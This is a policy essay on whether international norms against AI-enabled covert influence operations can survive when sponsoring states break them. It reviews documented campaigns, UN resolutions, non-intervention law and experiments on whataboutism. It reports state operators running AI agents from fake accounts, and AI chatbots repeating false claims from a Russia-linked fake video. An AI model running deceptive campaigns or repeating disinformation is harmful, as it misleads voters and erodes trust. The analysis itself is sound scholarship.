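# Can norms against AI-enabled influence operations survive when their sponsors violate them?

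## What states have promised about covert influence, and how to tell whether a promise holds

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to change what a foreign public believes or does. Policy writers mostly use the term for covert efforts, in which the people responsible hide who they are. A foreign ministry that posts under its own name is practising public diplomacy, but it is running an influence operation if it posts the same sentences through a few hundred invented citizens. An influence operation is AI-enabled when AI models write or fabricate the content, run the fake accounts or plan the campaign.

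Some governments that run covert influence operations also ask other governments to stop, which raises the question of whether a rule against them can hold while its promoters break it. In the spring of 2022, for example, the United States helped bring forward the UN Human Rights Council's *Role of States in countering the negative impact of disinformation* (2022), a resolution that calls on "all States to refrain from conducting or sponsoring disinformation campaigns". DiResta recounts in *Fewer Bots, More Ads* that in August of that year, researchers at Stanford and at Graphika, a company that maps online networks, published a study of pro-Western operations that had links to the Pentagon and had used well over 100 accounts, which Twitter and Meta had taken down.

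A norm is a shared expectation about how states ought to behave, whether or not a treaty states it. Its sponsors are the states that propose it, draft it or publicly champion it, and a sponsor is hypocritical when its conduct contradicts the norm. A state that runs fake accounts but has never condemned anyone else for doing so may cause the same harm, but it is not hypocritical because it contradicts nothing it has said.

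Norms of this sort are easy to join. Dias (2023), in *Study on International Norms for Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI)*, a paper by an Oxford lawyer for an EU-Canada policy project, describes them as political agreements without legal force. Dias counts that as their main strength, because states will agree to more when they do not fear a formal commitment, and because signing looks good and demands little. But this also makes a sponsor's intentions hard to judge. If signing demands almost nothing, governments will sign whether or not they mean to keep the promise.

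The European Union's diplomatic service calls the activity foreign information manipulation and interference, or FIMI. Its definition, which Dias quotes, describes "a mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that threatens or could harm values, procedures and political processes. The EU therefore concedes that most of what it objects to breaks no law. The behaviour must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and the actor may be a state, a private group or a proxy. The definition applies whether or not the message is true, so accurate stories pushed by a network of invented people can count as FIMI. Disinformation, in Dias's usage, means information that its authors know to be false. Several of the texts below restrict only disinformation and leave much covert influence unrestricted.

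### What AI has changed

AI first made these operations faster and larger. *Cheap Tricks*, a November 2025 Graphika report by Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, reviewed nine documented operations and found more content, produced faster, with little gain in quality. CopyCop, a network with ties to Russia, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, many of them imitating real news outlets. Its operators published nearly identical headlines across sites and sometimes left their AI prompts in the finished articles. Shadow Play, a set of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels, had published more than 4,500 video essays with synthetic voices by 2023. The channels drew 120 million views, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy judged that they had won little genuine engagement.

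Graphika measured reach by publicly visible engagement and studied only operations that researchers had already caught, so its sample could not include a skilful campaign that nobody had noticed. The French agency that tracks foreign digital interference was more concerned about CopyCop than Graphika was, and reported that it had reached very high visibility. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* reached a different conclusion from Graphika about quality. It compared pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X across 2024, 2025 and 2026 and concluded that they had come to behave more like people, partly to evade the platforms' automated detection. Two Six is a contractor with a commercial interest in the threat, but its data are more recent than Graphika's.

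In 2026, operators in Iran, China and Israel set hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to open fake accounts and post from them with very little human help, according to *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026). US officials told the reporters that the campaigns were crude. However, the campaigns no longer needed most of the labour that used to limit such work.

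### Whether the operations change minds

More output does harm only if it changes what readers think, say or do, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. DiResta's October 2026 article *Production, Persuasion, and Power* accepts that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. Simon and Altay argue in *Don't Panic Yet* (2025) that the large effects many people predicted for the 2024 elections did not arrive, and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed AI. They point out that persuading a mass audience is hard and that media effects are complicated. The Princeton political scientist Jacob Shapiro made a similar argument in an October 2025 talk, summarised in CREST's *Disinformation* (2025). He said that people often overstate the impact of these campaigns and that there was little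 evidence that language models were amplifying propaganda, but he was speaking before the agent-run campaigns came to light.

The best evidence for the other side comes from experiments with chatbots. In a *Scaling Laws* conversation (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026), David Rand of Cornell described research in which talking with an AI model shifted voters' preferences between candidates. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* cites work from late 2025 in which chatbots moved political views substantially more than traditional political advertising did. Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, suggests that the effect comes from the quantity of plausible information a model can supply and doesn't require psychological profiles of the target. These results contradict Simon and Altay less directly than they may seem to, because people in persuasion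 experiments have agreed to hold a conversation, while a fake account has to win the attention of someone scrolling past. Most of the accounts in Graphika's cases failed to do that.

A third body of evidence concerns operations that may not aim to persuade. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University discuss their new study of 11 invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. A Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 released the stories over about a year and a half. Each contained a word that people hardly ever used alongside Zelenskyy's name, such as "Cartier" or "yacht", so the researchers could measure what share of X posts mentioning him also used that word before and after the story appeared. The share began near zero. In the week after release, an average of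 about 8% of all talk about Zelenskyy on X concerned the planted story. Linvill thinks the operators want to change what people talk about, partly because politicians judge public opinion by that talk.

The method measures how much people talked about the stories and cannot show that anyone believed them, since a post mocking the yacht counts the same as a post repeating it. Even so, 8% is too high to dismiss the stories as slop that nobody reads. Chatbots can also spread such falsehoods. In October 2026, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from a Russia-linked fake video about a Texas Senate candidate, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A voter who tried to check the claims could have received them again from a more trusted source.

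If the operations achieve little, a state gives up little by abandoning them, but its neighbours will also see little reason to punish a breach. If they work, victims have a reason to enforce the norm, but every intelligence service has a stronger reason to break it. The Clemson result also matters for drafting, because a ban that required proof of changed beliefs or votes would miss Storm-1516.

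### Why the law of non-intervention misses most propaganda

International law already forbids states to intervene in one another's affairs. The rule is customary, meaning that it rests on the consistent practice of states and binds all of them, whether or not they have signed a treaty. The International Court of Justice gave the best-known statement of the rule in 1986, when it ruled on American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. The judges held that intervention is wrongful when it uses coercion, which they called the very essence of the offence, on matters that each state may decide freely, such as its political system and foreign policy.

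Benincasa (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Disinformation and International Law*, applies the non-intervention rule to disinformation through a two-part test. The operation must affect a sovereign function of the target state, such as elections or health services, and it must lead the state to do something it would not willingly have done. Suppose that a foreign service invents a scandal about a candidate, half a million voters believe it, and the candidate loses. The operation plainly affected an election, but it did not force the state or any voter to do anything, since the voters chose freely on the basis of a lie. Dias describes the same difficulty in terms of causation. Information acts on the mind, and the audience must still decide to act before any physical or wider social harm follows. Dias still sees a role for the law, because many rules depend on whether harm was foreseeable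 and some do not require any result. The non-intervention rule, however, still requires coercion.

Some lawyers think that concealment can make an influence operation coercive. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of cyber operations, argued in 2018 that voters who do not know that a foreign government is speaking to them cannot weigh what they hear, and so lose some of their freedom to choose. The argument fits covert operations well, and overt propaganda would remain lawful under it. But it stretches "coercion" to include deception, and many governments have declined to go that far.

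Benincasa's survey of official positions, most of them published between 2019 and 2022, shows how far apart governments are on whether influence operations can be coercive. Germany compares an operation's scale and effects with those of coercion in the ordinary sense. Poland and New Zealand accept that a broad campaign can be coercive if it affects a sovereign function. Britain says that covert interference in elections could be coercive in some cases. Canada and Finland do not think influence operations can be coercive, and the United States, Italy and the Netherlands are somewhere in between. Canada's position is awkward because, a year after publishing it, Canada launched an international declaration against state-led disinformation, asking states to give up something that, on its own reading, the rule of non-intervention allows.

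The line matters because a breach of international law entitles the victim to take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the offender stop. Without a breach, the victim can only expose the operation, complain and impose sanctions that are lawful anyway. Benincasa wants democracies to say which methods or effects they regard as coercive, while keeping some strategic ambiguity. That ambiguity preserves a government's options for responding to others, but it also leaves room for its own services to run such operations, a drawback he does not dwell on.

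### What the United Nations has agreed on security

Because the law covers so little, states have written political texts. Those with the widest support come from UN talks on the security of information and communications technology (ICT). Experts from 25 states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed by consensus on the UN's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021). They noted "a worrying increase in States' malicious use of ICT-enabled covert information campaigns" and warned that such campaigns undermine trust, may escalate and can threaten international peace and security. This wording fits influence operations unusually closely because it covers covert campaigns by states and does not require the content to be false.

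That sentence is in the chapter on threats, though, and none of the group's eleven norms, which are in the next chapter, mentions information campaigns. The nearest thing to a restraint is the experts' commentary on the first norm, which encourages states to refrain from ICT activities that can threaten international peace and security. The two passages together can support an expectation that states will not run covert campaigns, but a government that wants to run one can reject that reading. It can also cite the experts' own account of norms as voluntary, non-binding, and not meant to limit action that international law otherwise permits. Under the coercion requirement, most covert propaganda is lawful because it does not coerce, so the norms do not seek to prohibit it.

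A working group open to every UN member continued the talks until July 2025. The United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), which states also adopted by consensus, repeats the 2021 warning about covert campaigns almost word for word and adds a mention of states in transition or emerging from armed conflict. A separate paragraph describes AI as having lowered the barriers to malicious activity, "including through AI-generated malware and deep fakes", but the report does not link AI to covert campaigns. The states recommended discussing norms further in a new permanent body. Russia and China had already proposed their own code of conduct, which the 2021 experts noted but did not adopt.

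### What states have said about disinformation

A second set of texts comes from the UN's human rights bodies. *Countering disinformation for the promotion and protection of human rights* (2021), which Pakistan introduced and the General Assembly adopted without a vote, was the Assembly's first resolution devoted to disinformation. The Assembly calls on states to counter disinformation through education, awareness-raising and other policies that respect free expression, but does not ask them to refrain from producing it. Because the resolution treats states only as defenders against disinformation, even governments with active propaganda services could support it.

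The Human Rights Council went further three months later, with a resolution that Ukraine, the United States, Britain and others brought forward soon after Russia's full-scale invasion. Its call to refrain covers campaigns "domestically or transnationally for political or other purposes", with no exception for national security. The Council adopted it without a vote on 1 April 2022, but China and Venezuela dissociated themselves from the text. Venezuela alleged that some of the sponsors were themselves behind disinformation campaigns, according to Global Issues' *UN's rights council adopts 'fake news' resolution* (2022), a reprint of the UN's own news report. Some sponsors were therefore accused of hypocrisy on the day of adoption, four months before the study of the accounts with Pentagon links appeared.

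The Council returned to the subject in 2024 and in the summer of 2026. The draft of the latest text, the UN Human Rights Council's *Role of States in countering the negative impact of disinformation* (2026), repeats the 2022 call to refrain word for word. It replaces a phrase about "hybrid influence operations" with the EU's term, foreign information manipulation and interference, and adds AI to the text, with a warning that generative models increase the speed and scale of manipulation. It also requests a study from the UN's human rights office on AI in the spread of disinformation, including automated systems and coordinated campaigns. The study is due at the Council's 67th session, which on its usual calendar falls in early 2028. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Human Rights Council Urges Governments to Respect, Protect Freedom of Expression* (2026) reports that the Council adopted the resolution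 by consensus on 6 July. Forty states sponsored the draft. The United States, a sponsor in 2022, was not among them.

Both resolutions may not cover operations that deceive people only about who is speaking. The Council describes disinformation as false or manipulated information intended to deceive, but an operation can use invented citizens to circulate genuine leaked documents or ordinary opinions. Someone could argue that the invented citizens are themselves manipulated information, but a government defending its own operation would argue that they are not.

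Outside the UN, smaller groups of like-minded states have made the promise more directly. In a 2022 statement, the Freedom Online Coalition, then 32 countries, called for abstaining from "conducting and sponsoring disinformation campaigns", according to Canada's Foreign Interference Commission. In September 2023, Canada and the Netherlands launched the Global Declaration on Information Integrity Online. Digital Watch's *Canada and the Netherlands launch initiative to curtail online disinformation* lists 27 initial signatories, including the United States and Britain. Global Affairs Canada, the Canadian foreign ministry, summarizes the first commitment as to "abstain from and condemn state-led disinformation campaigns" and presents the declaration as partly a response to generative AI. No body checks whether the signatories abstain. In January 2024, the United States launched a framework against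 foreign information manipulation that concentrated on countering other states' operations.

Two broader digital agreements promise less than their titles might suggest. President Emmanuel Macron of France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in November 2018. Its supporters make a defensive promise to strengthen their capacity to prevent foreign interference in elections through malicious cyber activity. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024 as an annex to their Pact for the Future, commits them to cooperate against disinformation and to reduce the risks of information manipulation. It asks technology companies to identify and label AI-generated material but does not ask governments to stop their own covert campaigns.

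Macron's second Paris Call, on AI safety and security, dates from 9 November 2026. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) opens with an ambition to lay the foundations for safe adoption of AI while addressing the cross-border risks of the most advanced models. The main promise was shutdown mechanisms, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the text lacks teeth. *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) lists the state signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The United States, Russia and China did not sign, so the declaration cannot restrain their services, whose conduct matters most here.

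The table sets the other texts side by side.

| Text | Who promoted it | Does it restrain the signatory's own services? | Does it name AI? | Does it exempt national security? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of non-intervention (customary law) | No single promoter; binds all states | Yes, with legal force, but only against coercion | No | No, though the coercion test lets most propaganda through |
| Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, 2018 | France | No; supporters promise to help prevent election interference | No | No ban from which to exempt anything |
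| UN expert group report, 2021 | 25 states by consensus, including the US, Russia and China | Weakly; general encouragement to refrain from threats to peace | Only "new and emerging technologies", among the threats | No, but norms do not limit otherwise lawful action |
| General Assembly resolution 76/227, 2021 | Pakistan | No; asks states to counter disinformation | No | No ban from which to exempt anything |
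| Human Rights Council resolution 49/21, 2022 | Ukraine, the US, Britain and others | Yes, as a request, for disinformation | No | No |
| Global Declaration on Information Integrity Online, 2023 | Canada and the Netherlands | Yes, as a political pledge, for disinformation | Yes | Not in the pledge to abstain |
| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | UN members collectively | No; commits states to cooperate against disinformation | Yes, in requests to companies | No ban from which to exempt anything |
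| UN working group report, 2025 | UN members by consensus | Weakly, as in 2021 | Yes, but apart from covert campaigns | No, but norms do not limit otherwise lawful action |
| Human Rights Council resolution, 2026 | 40 states, without the US | Yes, as a request, for disinformation | Yes | No |

A real ban would have to forbid a government's own services from running covert operations, and it would have to cover hidden senders as well as false messages. It would need legal force, a way to check compliance, an agreed consequence for breaches, and the main operators as parties. No text now in force comes near to meeting these requirements. The 2026 resolution is the closest in substance because it addresses a state's own conduct, mentions AI and has no national security exception, but it is only a request, it concerns disinformation, and nobody will check compliance. The 2021 experts named the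 right activity but did not prohibit it. Some older treaties do bind their parties, but on narrower subjects. A 1936 League of Nations convention covers radio broadcasts, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit propaganda for war by law.

The near-absence of explicit national security exemptions is less encouraging than it looks, because governments negotiate exemptions when they expect a rule to constrain them. They have had no need to do so here, since none of the political texts carries a penalty.

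### Four signs of a robust norm

States can follow a norm that has no legal force and ignore a treaty that does, so the wording of a promise is not enough to tell whether it holds. In *Norms under Challenge* (2019), the political scientists Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann call a norm robust when those it addresses widely accept its claims and it generally guides what they do. They propose two indicators of acceptance, concordance and the reactions of third parties to violations, and two of conduct, compliance and implementation.

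Concordance is agreement in words. It can be seen in what governments sign, what they say in debates and whether they repeat the commitment when it has become inconvenient. For covert influence, the signs that concordance is weakening are states that stop supporting a text they once backed, as the United States did between 2022 and 2026, and wording that is cut back from one version to the next, though the wording of the Human Rights Council's call has not been.

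When a state breaks the norm, other states may protest, impose sanctions, expel diplomats or say nothing. Silence is hard to interpret when the operation is covert, because a government may be indifferent, lack proof, or be running something similar and prefer not to raise the subject. If only the victim and its allies object, they may be invoking the norm only because it helps them in their quarrel with the violator.

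The obvious test of a norm is compliance, or whether states behave as the norm requires. For secret activity it is also the least reliable test, because observers see only the operations that fail to stay hidden. A single breach also proves little. The judges in the Nicaragua case reasoned that when a state breaks a rule but defends itself by appealing to an exception within it, its defence tends to confirm the rule. Similarly, a government that denies owning its fake accounts is admitting that it ought not to have them, while one that openly says everybody is entitled to such accounts has begun to attack the norm.

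Implementing a promise means turning it into domestic law, budgets, orders and institutions. For this norm, that would be a statute or directive forbidding a state's own military and intelligence services to run covert accounts abroad, with someone able to check compliance. A law against foreign influence operations at home is weak evidence of implementation, because a state has good reason to pass one whatever its own services are doing.

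## What hypocrisy does to a norm

The four signs of robustness can show that a norm is weakening, but not whether its sponsor's breaches are the cause. Some scholars of international relations think hypocrisy erodes the authority a norm depends on. Others reply that for centuries rulers have broken the rules they praise without abolishing them, or that a government that hides a breach still takes the rule seriously.

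### How a sponsor's breaches could erode a norm

Finnemore (2008), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, argues that the world's dominant power often fails to get its way partly because it can use its strength effectively only if other states accept its power as legitimate. It loses that acceptance if its hypocrisy is unrestrained. But Finnemore does not think a dominant power should avoid hypocrisy altogether. Judicious hypocrisy can reconcile a state's ideals with its interests, and a principle that a state often breaks can still have lasting political effects. Her example is decades of American hypocrisy about democracy and human rights.

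Finnemore and Henry Farrell applied the argument to American secrets in a 2013 article for *Foreign Affairs*, which Farrell republished on the blog Crooked Timber in *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (Farrell, 2013). Chelsea Manning, an army private, had given diplomatic cables to WikiLeaks, and Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency analyst, had disclosed the agency's surveillance. The leaks mostly confirmed what experts already suspected, but they supplied documentary proof. Until then the United States had suffered little for its double standards, because allies benefited from the order it ran and complained in private, it could retaliate against critics, and China and Russia were poorly placed to criticize it when their own records were no better.

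Hacking was the article's main example. Before the leaks, US officials were preparing a public campaign against Chinese hacking. Chinese officials knew the United States hacked China too, but avoided saying so to protect the relationship. After Snowden confirmed the American operations, a spokesperson for China's defence ministry publicly accused the United States of hypocrisy. Farrell and Finnemore concluded that Washington had been forced to abandon its campaign. They also doubted that anyone would accept Washington's distinction between hacking for commercial secrets, which it condemned, and hacking for national security, which it defended.

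A hypocrisy cost is the support or credibility that a state loses when others see it act against a norm it promotes. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online for commercial gain. The agreement covered only the kind of hacking that the United States said it did not do, and it did not restrict ordinary espionage. This suggests that a sponsor can avoid much of this loss by promoting a narrower norm.

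A sponsor can also close the gap between its words and its conduct by changing its conduct or giving up the words. The 2013 article urged the United States to change its conduct, though Farrell admitted in a comment below it that he was probably less hopeful than it sounded. By May 2017, Farrell and Finnemore were arguing that Donald Trump was not a hypocrite and that this was bad for the international order. Their 2018 essay, *Hypocrisy is a Useful Tool in Foreign Affairs*, described hypocrisy as a middle course between a United States without ideals and one that refused to work with any government that behaved badly.

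If they are right, a sponsor that ends its hypocrisy by dropping a norm may do more harm than one that keeps promoting it while quietly violating it. The United States no longer sponsors the Human Rights Council's call to refrain from disinformation campaigns, so critics have less reason to accuse it of hypocrisy on the subject, but the call has lost its most powerful backer. The change may have little to do with disinformation, since the Trump administration ended American participation in the Council in 2025.

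### Why a norm might survive them

Stephen Krasner, a political scientist at Stanford, described sovereignty as "organized hypocrisy" in a 1999 book. For centuries rulers had proclaimed that outsiders have no authority inside a state's borders, while stronger states ignored the principle when it suited them. Krasner argued that rulers mostly do what serves their interests and talk about principles because people whose support they need expect them to. Since talking about a principle is useful even when states violate it, a violation gives nobody much reason to stop.

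On this view, the 2022 exposure of accounts linked to the Pentagon should have changed very little. Governments that endorsed texts against disinformation for their own reasons would keep endorsing them and running campaigns. A norm that governments endorse but often break can last a long time and protect hardly anyone, so its survival is weak evidence of its strength.

Michael Poznansky argues that the way governments break rules can show respect for them. He studied American attempts to overthrow foreign governments after 1945, when states had written non-intervention into their new charters. He argues that American leaders acted openly when they could claim a legal exemption, such as an invitation from neighbouring states, and covertly when they could not. They invaded the Dominican Republic in 1965 and Grenada in 1983 openly, but tried to hide their role when they sent Cuban exiles to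 the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and worked against Salvador Allende in Chile. Covert action let them pretend to comply and avoid the charge of breaking rules they expected others to keep.

This reasoning is harder to apply to fake accounts. A government can overthrow another one openly, so if it chooses secrecy it must have some further reason, plausibly the wish to appear law-abiding. But a fake account is useful only while readers believe it is real. Operators would hide the sender even if no norm existed, so concealment is weak evidence that a norm exists.

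A government's statements after an operation is exposed are better evidence, because secrecy no longer helps the operation. Researchers could also compare operations that a government can defend in public, such as deceiving an enemy army in wartime, with those it cannot. If it acknowledges the first kind and conceals the second, the norm is probably having some effect.

### What violators say when they are caught

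A violator's defence can strengthen or weaken a norm. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann distinguish two kinds of dispute. In a dispute over application, a state accepts the norm but argues that it does not cover the act. In a dispute over validity, a state argues that the norm is wrong or no longer binds.

Suppose journalists trace 200 fake accounts to a defence ministry. If the ministry replies that the accounts posted only accurate news, and that it therefore kept its promise to abstain from disinformation, it is disputing how the norm applies. That argument would have some merit, since several of the existing texts cover only disinformation. If the ministry instead says that every serious power runs such accounts and that it intends to continue, it is disputing whether the norm is valid.

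Like the judges in the Nicaragua case, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann think that disputes over a norm's application can strengthen it. The parties may also settle a question that the drafters left open. Disputes over a norm's validity are more likely to weaken it. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Morse and Pratt (2025) see a danger in disputes over application too, because states may carve out so many exceptions that nobody can recognise the original rule.

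Whataboutism, or answering an accusation by pointing to the accuser's own similar conduct, fits neither category well. Someone who says "you do it too" seems to concede that the conduct is wrong, since otherwise there would be nothing to complain about. But governments that use the argument usually want the accuser to drop the subject, and seldom propose that both sides stop. Chow and Levin (2024), in *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes*, argue that it undermines norms for this reason. Ordinary shaming separates states that behave badly from states that behave better, but whataboutism treats them all as equally guilty, so that no criticism counts.

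One of their examples is the trial of the German admiral Karl Dönitz at Nuremberg. His lawyer presented evidence that the US Navy had waged the same unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific that the prosecution accused Dönitz of waging in the Atlantic. The judges upheld the law of submarine warfare by finding that he had broken it, but they did not count those breaches in setting his sentence, in part because one of the states that had drafted the law had broken it as well. He served ten years for other crimes.

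### How norms disappear

Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn, who have studied norms that did not survive, argue that decay begins when some states break or openly challenge a norm and the others fail to punish them. More states then see that breaches go unpunished and join in, and the norm can collapse quickly if circumstances change fast. States also find it easier to attack a norm openly when few others are strongly attached to it. Most of these conditions hold for covert influence. The promises carry no penalties, AI is changing the practice rapidly, and most of the texts date from 2021 or later.

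Sarah Percy and Wayne Sandholtz argue that norms rarely die. States connect each norm to others, which makes it hard to abandon one on its own. A norm that seems to have died has often only changed in scope. The expectation that states will not run covert propaganda is connected to the principles of non-intervention and free elections, and no major government proposes to abandon either. But Percy and Sandholtz are writing about established norms. If governments have only repeated a promise in resolutions and never acted on it, its failure would show that the norm never took hold.

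Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that exposing secret breaches of a rule, the usual remedy, can weaken compliance with it. Many governments will keep a rule only while they believe that most others are keeping it, and every publicised breach makes them more pessimistic. For example, a government might be willing to give up its fake accounts if at least seven in ten of its rivals did the same, and might believe that eight in ten already have. If a series of exposures lowers that estimate to six in ten, the government has a reason to cheat.

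Carnegie and Carson developed the argument from nuclear proliferation, where the United States has sometimes kept quiet about violations it had detected. Reports on fake accounts could have the same side effect, since readers learn how many governments run such accounts. The strength of the effect depends on what governments already believe. An intelligence service that has always assumed its rivals cheat will learn little from another report.

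### What the experiments found

Chow and Levin tested whataboutism on 2,452 American adults in August and September 2021. Each person read two fictional stories set in 2027. In one, Russia, Turkey or Germany secretly gives $60 million to an opposition candidate in a French presidential election, and the United States denounces the interference and promises to punish it. In the other, the United States responds the same way to a foreign government's mistreatment of refugees. In both stories, the accused government then declines to comment, denies the charge or accuses the United States of double standards. When it accuses the United States, the story includes confirmation from independent fact-checkers.

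When the accused government declined to comment, 56% of respondents approved of how the United States had behaved and 59% supported economic sanctions. Both figures fell most when the accused government cited recent American misconduct of the same kind. In the election story, it claimed that the United States had funded its preferred candidates in at least 23 elections since 2000. Across both stories, such replies cut approval to 38% and support for sanctions to 49%. Citing older misconduct of the same kind, such as interference between 1946 and 1959, cut approval by 13 points and support for sanctions by nine. When the accused government brought up an unrelated matter, American torture of terrorist suspects, approval fell by seven points and support for sanctions hardly changed.

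The speaker's identity made little difference. Recent and similar examples cut approval by 21 points when Russia raised them and by 22 points when Germany did, though the results for Turkey were less consistent. Chow and Levin think this is because whataboutism relies on facts about the listener's own country, so the listener does not have to trust the speaker. The fact-checkers probably helped by providing independent confirmation, which an accused government can rarely offer on the spot. Leaked documents can provide it in real disputes, which fits Farrell and Finnemore's view that proof does more damage than suspicion. Drezner, in *Hypocrisy and Cynicism in World Politics*, also notes that Russian and Chinese propaganda about American hypocrisy has the advantage of being partly true.

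A second experiment, with 3,200 Americans in January 2022, let the United States reply. In the refugee story, a spokesperson who conceded the problem and said that the government had taken steps to fix it recovered 11 points of approval. No reply worked in the election story, whether the spokesperson dismissed the charge as a distraction, said that American interference had promoted democracy, or promised that the government had reviewed its policies. Covert propaganda is much closer to election interference than to the treatment of refugees, which suggests that a sponsor would struggle to win back approval with a reply. However, even a state that intends to cheat could make these replies, and a signal that such a state would be unwilling to send might do better.

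Most of the governments that a sponsor has to win over are foreign, and their citizens may react differently from Americans. *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, a working paper by Chaudoin and Lim (2025), reports on an October 2024 survey of 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey. A control group read only that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022. The others read one more sentence, which said that Russian leaders had been accused of war crimes by either the United States or the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for such crimes. Everyone then rated how likely it was that Russian leaders had committed war crimes, on a 100-point scale.

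The control group's average was 68.7. The American accusation lowered it by 2.1 points, the opposite of what an accuser wants, while the Court's accusation had no measurable effect. Trust in the United States fell by about 1.5 points among readers of its accusation, and trust in the Court rose by about 1.8 points among readers of the Court's.

Chaudoin and Lim explain the backfire with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence. Let π be the probability a listener gives to Russian guilt before the accusation, and let α and β be the number of times she thinks the accuser has been right and wrong in the past. After the accusation, her probability becomes πα / (πα + (1 − π)β). If she starts at 70% and thinks the accuser is right four times in five, she ends at about 90%. If she thinks it is right only twice in five, she ends at about 61%, because an accusation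 from a source she thinks is usually wrong makes her doubt Russian guilt. The data roughly fit this account, as the American accusation did the most harm, a fall of 4.4 points, among people who were relatively sure of Russian guilt and relatively distrustful of the United States.

These effects are small, and the effects on policy are even smaller. The paper's introduction mentions lower support for sanctions on Russia, but in the appendix the average effects of the American accusation on support for sanctions and for aid to Ukraine are too small to distinguish from zero. The experiment also never mentioned American misconduct, so it measured distrust of the United States in general. Another result in the appendix comes closer to measuring the effect of hypocrisy. People who rated it ten points more likely that the United States had itself broken the laws of war trusted it about two points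 less, on average. This is only a correlation, and someone who dislikes the United States for other reasons would probably answer both questions unfavourably.

Morse and Pratt studied the defences an accused government can use. In September 2024 about 2,800 American adults read stories in which an unnamed country invades its neighbour or imprisons its opponents. The country declined to comment, denied the allegation, argued that the law was out of date, or pleaded special circumstances, such as the need to defend itself against countries that harbour terrorists. In some versions a UN expert body then contradicted the country. Respondents rated their support for four punishments, including economic penalties, and the researchers combined these ratings into one index.

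A denial lowered the index by 0.16, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Disputing the law's application by pleading special circumstances lowered it by 0.28. Disputing the law's validity had no statistically significant effect. The UN's reply fully reversed the drop caused by the denial, but only about a third of the drop caused by the dispute over application.

The defence that Deitelhoff and Zimmermann consider most dangerous to a norm was therefore the least effective in this experiment, which gives governments a reason to avoid it. But disputing how the norm applies, which may do it no harm in principle, was the best way to escape punishment for breaking it. The result on denials is more relevant to covert influence, because denial is the obvious response to exposure. That result is less encouraging than it looks, because the UN body in the invasion story cited physical evidence and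 eyewitnesses, and no international body investigates fake accounts in that way.

A sponsor must also answer to its own voters. In *Strategies of Contestation*, Morse and Pratt (2022) asked Americans to react to their own government violating international rules on torture, trade and chemical weapons. Apologizing, trying to shift the blame and attacking the rules all reduced the damage to the government's standing without removing it, and each appealed to different voters. A leader whose supporters distrust international institutions may even gain by defending a violation openly. The damage hypocrisy does at home therefore depends partly on who is in office.

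### What opinion surveys cannot show about governments

None of these experiments observed a government making a decision. Even after the most damaging replies in Chow and Levin's first experiment, about half of the respondents still supported sanctions, which would be enough for a government that wanted to impose them. Governments also know things that the public does not, so survey respondents who are learning of such conduct for the first time are a poor guide to how a foreign ministry would react. Chinese officials, for example, knew about American hacking long before Snowden, and his documents changed what they were willing to say in public more than what they believed.

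Besides approval and sanctions, Chow and Levin asked whether the accused country was the moral equal of the United States, whether the United States was the right country to police others, and whether its criticism was sincere. They did not ask whether it is acceptable to secretly fund a foreign candidate. Their results show that a sponsor loses some of its power to enforce a norm, but not whether people think less of the norm itself.

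Evidence from officials is limited. In an interview for Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2024), Chow and Levin said they had wanted to survey political elites but lacked the resources. Morse and Pratt recruited 285 officials through LinkedIn, and the officials' answers broadly resembled the American public's. But only 2% of the people they contacted took part, and 56% of the final sample worked for the US government. They recruited in nine countries where English is an official language, which excluded the governments of Russia and China.

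### Four predictions

Historical cases can fill some of these gaps, because they show what governments did over years or decades after a norm's sponsor violated it. The theories and experiments lead to four predictions that these cases can support or contradict.

1. If hypocrisy erodes norms, then once a sponsor's breach becomes public, other states will object less to breaches by third parties and some will withdraw their support for the norm. The effect should be strongest when the sponsor's breach is recent and of the same kind. If Krasner is right, support and objections will continue much as before.
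2. A norm will keep its wording and its supporters when exposed violators deny the act or dispute the norm's application. It will lose them when violators dispute its validity and nobody punishes them.
3. An accusation will win wider support when an international body makes it on the basis of its own evidence than when a sponsor makes it alone. Where no such body exists, whataboutism will often be enough to limit the punishment.
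4. Public breaches that go unpunished will lead other states to start or expand programmes of their own. When a breach stays secret, the others should comply better before its exposure than after it, unless their intelligence services already suspect it.

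## Biological weapons: the Soviet programme under the 1972 convention

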